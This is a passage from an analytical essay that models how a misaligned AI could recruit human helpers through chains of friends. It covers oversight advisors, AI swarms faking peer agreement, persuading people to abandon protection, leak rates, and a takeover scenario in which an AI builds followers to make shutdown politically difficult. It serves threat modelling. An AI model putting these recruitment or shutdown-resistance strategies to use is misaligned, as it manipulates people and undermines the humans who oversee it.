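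Let E_f be the efficacy against requests from friends. R is then R0(1 − cE_f), and the herd immunity threshold is (1 − 1/R0)/E_f. The table uses R0 = 1.5. Its last column gives the attacker's chance of finding three helpers in the worked example at 99% coverage, assuming that protection against strangers is perfect (own arithmetic, with Poisson numbers of recruits):

| Efficacy against friends | R if everyone is covered | Coverage needed for R = 1 | Chance of three helpers at 99% coverage |
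|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 33% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 67% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 167% | 47% |
| 0 | 1.5 | none is enough | 51% |

At an efficacy of 0.2, the chains grow at every level of coverage. The last column matters more for a small plan. At 99% coverage, the attacker can expect only one direct recruit, but that person can now bring in the other two, so the attacker still has almost even odds against a protection that stops every stranger.

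Real attacks from trusted accounts have been much less successful than the Indiana experiment. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* traced 23 newly hijacked accounts to the 154 hijacked accounts in its data, or 0.15 each. It counted a new account only if the attacker used it to send more phishing emails, which is the right measure for a chain. But the study had no data on victims outside the sender's organisation, where more than half of the recipients were. If those recipients fell for the emails as often as colleagues did, the figure would be about 0.36 (own arithmetic), still far below 1.

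Most of these attackers made little use of friendship. Only 44 of the 154 seem to have targeted the account owner's recent contacts, so most recipients may never have met the person whose account sent the message. In 93% of incidents, the wording was generic enough to suit many organisations. Of the 107 attackers who got a reply, 27 wrote back to reassure a doubtful recipient. That low figure may partly reflect how much work the attackers were willing to do, whereas an AI system could answer every reply.

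### Recruits choose whom to ask

A person with measles infects whoever is nearby, but a recruit can pick the friends most likely to agree. Sociologists have studied this kind of choice mainly in religious groups. Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge (1980) obtained records of Mormon missionary work in Washington State. *networks and religion ties that bind* (2014) cites their figures, in which about 0.1% of door-to-door contacts led to a conversion, compared with 7% to 8% of referrals from members and close to 50% of meetings in the home of a Mormon friend or relative.

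The friend's influence can't account for all of a 500-fold difference. Members invite people who already seem interested, and someone who accepts an invitation to discuss religion at a friend's house has largely selected themselves. But this selection is as useful to an attacker as the influence, because recruits who can tell which of their friends would say yes need to make very few requests.

A recent study with better controls found a much smaller effect. In *What Missionary Activities Lead to Baptisms?*, Poulsen (2026) analysed weekly records from 233 missionaries in southern Brazil in 2011. An extra lesson with a local member present was associated with 1.8 times as many baptisms the following week as an extra lesson without one. Extra referrals from members had no significant link to baptisms, and Poulsen suggests that making new friends in the congregation mattered more than already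 having friends there. He cautions that the difference between lessons may not be causal, since missionaries may have brought members to the most promising ones.

Poulsen also found that contacting more strangers was not associated with more baptisms. This seems to contradict the worked example, where doubling the approaches doubles the helpers, but missionaries have limited hours, and each pair was already finding about eight new people a week to teach. An AI system that can hold all its conversations at once does not have this limit.

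The wider literature mostly finds that personal ties matter for recruitment. David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson (1980) found that successful movements recruited mainly through friends and family, and Walgrave and Wouters (2014), in *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest*, describe this as the prevailing view among scholars of social movements. But the 1980 study also found that the Hare Krishna movement recruited most of its members in public places, because joining meant giving up outside ties, which left members with few friends to recruit. Lewis (2014), in *Sects & Stats*, shows that social networks are not always the main way people first encounter new religions, and that recruitment patterns change as a movement develops. König (1999), in *Patterns of Movement Recruitment*, argues that New Age movements attract people who lack close networks. If an AI system succeeds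 mostly with lonely people, its recruits may have few others to bring in.

Recruits can also know which of their friends have an advisor, which a stranger would struggle to find out. Suppose each recruit has 100 friends and asks 15 of them, and one in ten unprotected friends agrees, so that R0 is 1.5. If protection is perfect and recruits choose friends at random, R falls below 1 once coverage passes a third. If they ask unprotected friends first, R stays at 1.5 until coverage reaches 85% and falls below 1 only above 90% (own arithmetic).

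Unprotected people may also know one another, like the unvaccinated children in Dutch schools. At 90% coverage, 10% of a recruit's friends would be unprotected if friendships were random, and R would be 0.15. If 40% of them were unprotected, R would be 0.6, and there would be 25 recruits in total instead of 12, including the attacker's 10 direct recruits (own arithmetic). In a tight circle of friends, though, most of the people a new recruit could ask have already heard the offer after a few rounds, so clustering helps a chain start more than it helps it keep growing.

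### When several friends have to agree

A person can catch measles from one exposure, but may not join a risky group until several people they know have joined. Sociologists call this second pattern *complex contagion*. An early example comes from Lofland and Stark's 1965 study of the first American members of the Unification Church. The people who joined tended to be those whose ties to members had come to outweigh their ties to everyone else.

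Damon Centola tested complex contagion in an experiment published in *Science* in 2010. He placed 1,528 volunteers in online networks and gave each a fixed set of anonymous "health buddies". When someone joined a health forum, the site emailed that person's buddies. In half of the networks, buddies tended to have other buddies in common, while in the other half Centola shuffled the links at random. The forum reached 54% of people in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones. Volunteers were more likely to join after hearing that a second buddy had joined than after hearing about only one.

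Clustering usually slows the spread of a disease because more of an infected person's contacts are already infected. It helps the spread of complex contagions, which people adopt only after exposure to several others, because two recruits who share friends can both try to persuade the same people.

R is a poor guide to this kind of spread. Suppose 10,000 people have 10 friends each, linked at random, and an unprotected person joins as soon as two of their friends have. A single recruit brings in nobody, so by the usual test the movement can't spread. The table shows what happens with larger numbers of starting recruits scattered through the group (own arithmetic, using averages for a large network and perfect protection):

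| Starting recruits | Final size with no coverage | Final size at 50% coverage | Final size at 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 68 | 57 | 53 |
| 100 | nearly 10,000 | 134 | 113 |
| 200 | nearly 10,000 | about 5,000 | 260 |

With no coverage, the tipping point is about 75 starting recruits. A movement that starts with more keeps growing, because each new member gives more people a second friend in it. With fewer, hardly anyone has two friends in the movement, and growth soon stops. Coverage of 50% raises the tipping point to about 166, and above roughly 72% no number of starting recruits is enough. Coverage therefore has a threshold here too, but below it, whether a given level is safe depends on how many recruits the attacker starts with.

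Complex contagion is bad for an attacker whose recruits are far apart. Suppose the attacker directly recruits 100 of a million people in the worked example with no protection, where each person again has 10 friends. On average, fewer than one other person would have two friends in the movement (own arithmetic). The same 100 recruits in one town of 10,000 could win over nearly everyone there. An attacker that wants a movement would therefore do better to concentrate on one community.

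An AI system may also be able to fake the agreement that people wait for. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe groups of AI agents that maintain false identities over time, coordinate with one another and adapt to the people they talk to. Such a swarm could make a view seem widely and independently supported. The paper argues that people follow what their peers appear to think more than they follow evidence, and that swarms could map social networks to find receptive communities.

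In the model above, a person with one fake friend in the movement will join after only one real friend does. If a fifth of the population had such a fake friend, each recruit would bring in 1.8 others on average, and the movement could grow from a single person. Stopping it would take 44% coverage with perfect protection. If the AI system gave someone two fake friends, that person would join without any real friends in the movement (own arithmetic).

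Whether people would treat a fake account as a friend is uncertain. Centola's volunteers responded to buddies they had never met, but he only asked them to join a free forum, not to commit a crime. Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional, and note that Russia's operation on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. 1% of users saw 70% of its posts. People ran that operation by hand, so the result is weak evidence about agents that can hold long personal conversations, but it shows that a large volume of fake content can have very little effect.

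The paper proposes optional "AI shields" that label posts likely to come from a swarm. Such a shield would discount fake friends, forcing the attacker to find real ones. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could corrupt the system by filing false reports against genuine users.

### Talking a friend out of protection

Someone with measles can't persuade a vaccinated friend to become susceptible again, but a recruit can ask a friend to stop using the advisor, saying that it's spying on them, that it's a nuisance, or that the authorities control it. The request is legal and may sound reasonable, and the friend is much more likely to agree to it than to a crime.

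Let w be the chance that a recruit persuades a protected friend to drop the advisor before making the real request. Efficacy against friends then falls from E to E(1 − w), and the coverage needed for R = 1 becomes

c = (1 − 1/R0)/(E(1 − w))

If R0 is 1.5 and the advisor is otherwise perfect, the coverage threshold rises from 33% to 67% when w is 0.5, and even full coverage is not enough when w is above two thirds. With the warden's efficacy of 0.535, full coverage is not enough when w is above 0.38 (own arithmetic).

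The formula leaves out people who drop their advisor and then refuse to help, though they are unprotected the next time the attacker contacts them directly. In the worked example, if 1% of the population dropped their advisors, coverage would fall from 99% to 98% and the attacker's chance of finding three helpers would rise from 8% to 32% (own arithmetic), even if the recruits' friends had agreed to nothing else.

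Protection can also spread between friends. In the simulation by Pilditch and colleagues, trained citizens passed their training on, and people often install software because a friend recommends it. A friend's warning may be more persuasive than an advisor's, for the same reason that a friend's offer is. There is no evidence yet on whether warnings or offers would spread faster.

### Secrecy and leaks

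The qualities that make friends good recruiters also make them dangerous to ask. A person with flu can infect dozens of people without deciding to, but someone recruiting for a serious crime has to reveal something incriminating each time they ask, so most people would ask very few others. If each recruit asks only three friends, half of them have to agree for R0 to reach 1.5. If each asks only one, R can't exceed 1 even if every friend agrees.

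Recruiting through friends is also a race between recruits and reports. Suppose one friend in ten agrees to help, and one in 50 of those who refuse reports the request. An attacker with one direct recruit then has a 72% chance of gaining two more helpers before the first report. The chance of reaching 100 helpers before that report is less than one in ten million (own arithmetic). If one report can end the campaign, the attacker can fairly easily build a short chain of recruits but almost never a long one.

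Some people will be reluctant to report someone they know, but others do. The brother of Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, went to the FBI after recognizing Kaczynski's ideas and style in a published manifesto. In the study of hijacked accounts, people reported 1,694 of the 1,902 phishing emails, although the share is inflated because the researchers built their data partly from such reports. Each email went to many recipients, and only one of them had to be suspicious enough to report it. Many attackers hid the recipients from one another, which made it harder for them to warn each other.

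A plot can also be exposed after everyone has agreed to take part. In 2016, the physicist David Robert Grimes published a model of how long a conspiracy can stay secret. From three exposed secrets, including the US government's mass surveillance programme and the Tuskegee syphilis study, he estimated that each person involved has at least a 4 in a million chance per year of giving the secret away. At that rate, a plot involving about 2,500 people would have a 95% chance of staying secret for five years.

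Critics object that Grimes estimated his leak rate only from secrets that came out, so it may be too high for conspiracies in general. But he also counted about 30,000 National Security Agency employees as sharing the surveillance secret, though far fewer would have known it, and this lowers his estimate of how likely each person was to leak it.

Even if the estimate were right, it wouldn't be reassuring. At 4 in a million per person per year, three helpers would have about a 1 in 80,000 chance of leaking within a year, and a plot with 1,000 people would have a 0.4% chance (own arithmetic). But government employees with careers and security clearances are a poor comparison for people who accept money from a stranger online. Suppose one in five of Iran's Israeli recruits ended up in court, as in one of the earlier assumptions, and one arrest was enough to expose a plot. Three recruits would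 then avoid exposure about half the time, and 30 recruits about 0.1% of the time (own arithmetic, treating arrests as independent).

An attacker that recruits each helper separately can limit the damage from an arrest, since the helpers don't know about each other. When friends recruit friends, they know about each other, so investigators can follow the chain from one person to the next. The attacker's need for secrecy therefore does most to prevent the long chains that a large covert plan would require. It does much less to prevent a plan that needs one direct recruit and two of that person's friends, and weak protection against recruitment by friends also does the most harm in these small plans.

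### Movements around chatbots

A public movement avoids the problem of secrecy because its members have nothing illegal to hide. Something like the beginnings of one appeared in 2025, when users of Reddit and other sites posted on behalf of personas that their chatbots had adopted, often in similar mystical language about spirals. Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) collected examples, most involving OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some users also shared text meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Separately, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days.

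These events fit some of the ways personal recruitment departs from the epidemic model. The users gathered on the same forums, where newcomers could see many people who seemed to agree. The personas passed from one user's chatbot to another's through text, a route that an advisor watching for human recruiters might miss. An advisor built on the same model might even adopt the persona. The protest also shows that people will organize to keep an AI system they are attached to.

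But nobody has measured how many others each of these users brought in, so R is unknown. People posting to strangers on a forum are also not recruiting through friends. The shared language could come from many people using the same model, without much spread between them. There is also no good evidence that any AI system planned the personas or used them to get help with a harmful project. Because the phenomenon depended heavily on one model, the company could have interrupted it by withdrawing that model, an option that has no parallel in an epidemic.

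*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes a scenario that goes well beyond these events. An AI system can influence people but can't yet seize physical infrastructure without risking shutdown, so it builds a base of human supporters, from true believers to opportunists, until switching it off becomes politically difficult. It gives different followers different messages, and the more committed ones learn to resist attempts to talk them out of supporting it. A recruit might similarly persuade a friend to distrust an advisor.

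The essay's author is "very uncertain" about the scenario and says that existing support for AI has not become an explicit movement. The scenario requires a long period in which AI is persuasive but physically weak, and it is less plausible if many competing systems have quicker ways to gain power. An obvious objection is that building a movement could provoke a shutdown as surely as seizing infrastructure would. The author replies that people notice overt threats more readily than gradual changes in opinion. That may be true in the early stages, but it is harder to believe once a movement is large enough to protect an AI system.

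A much smaller movement could still supply a few helpers. Suppose that 99% of the million people in the worked example have perfect protection, and that the other 10,000 are followers who gave up their advisors because the movement told them to. If they are ten times as willing to help as the average person, the attacker can expect 10 helpers instead of one, and its chance of finding three rises from 8% to 99.7% (own arithmetic). However, because the movement is public, defenders would find it easier to locate many of the unprotected people than in the usual case at 99% coverage.
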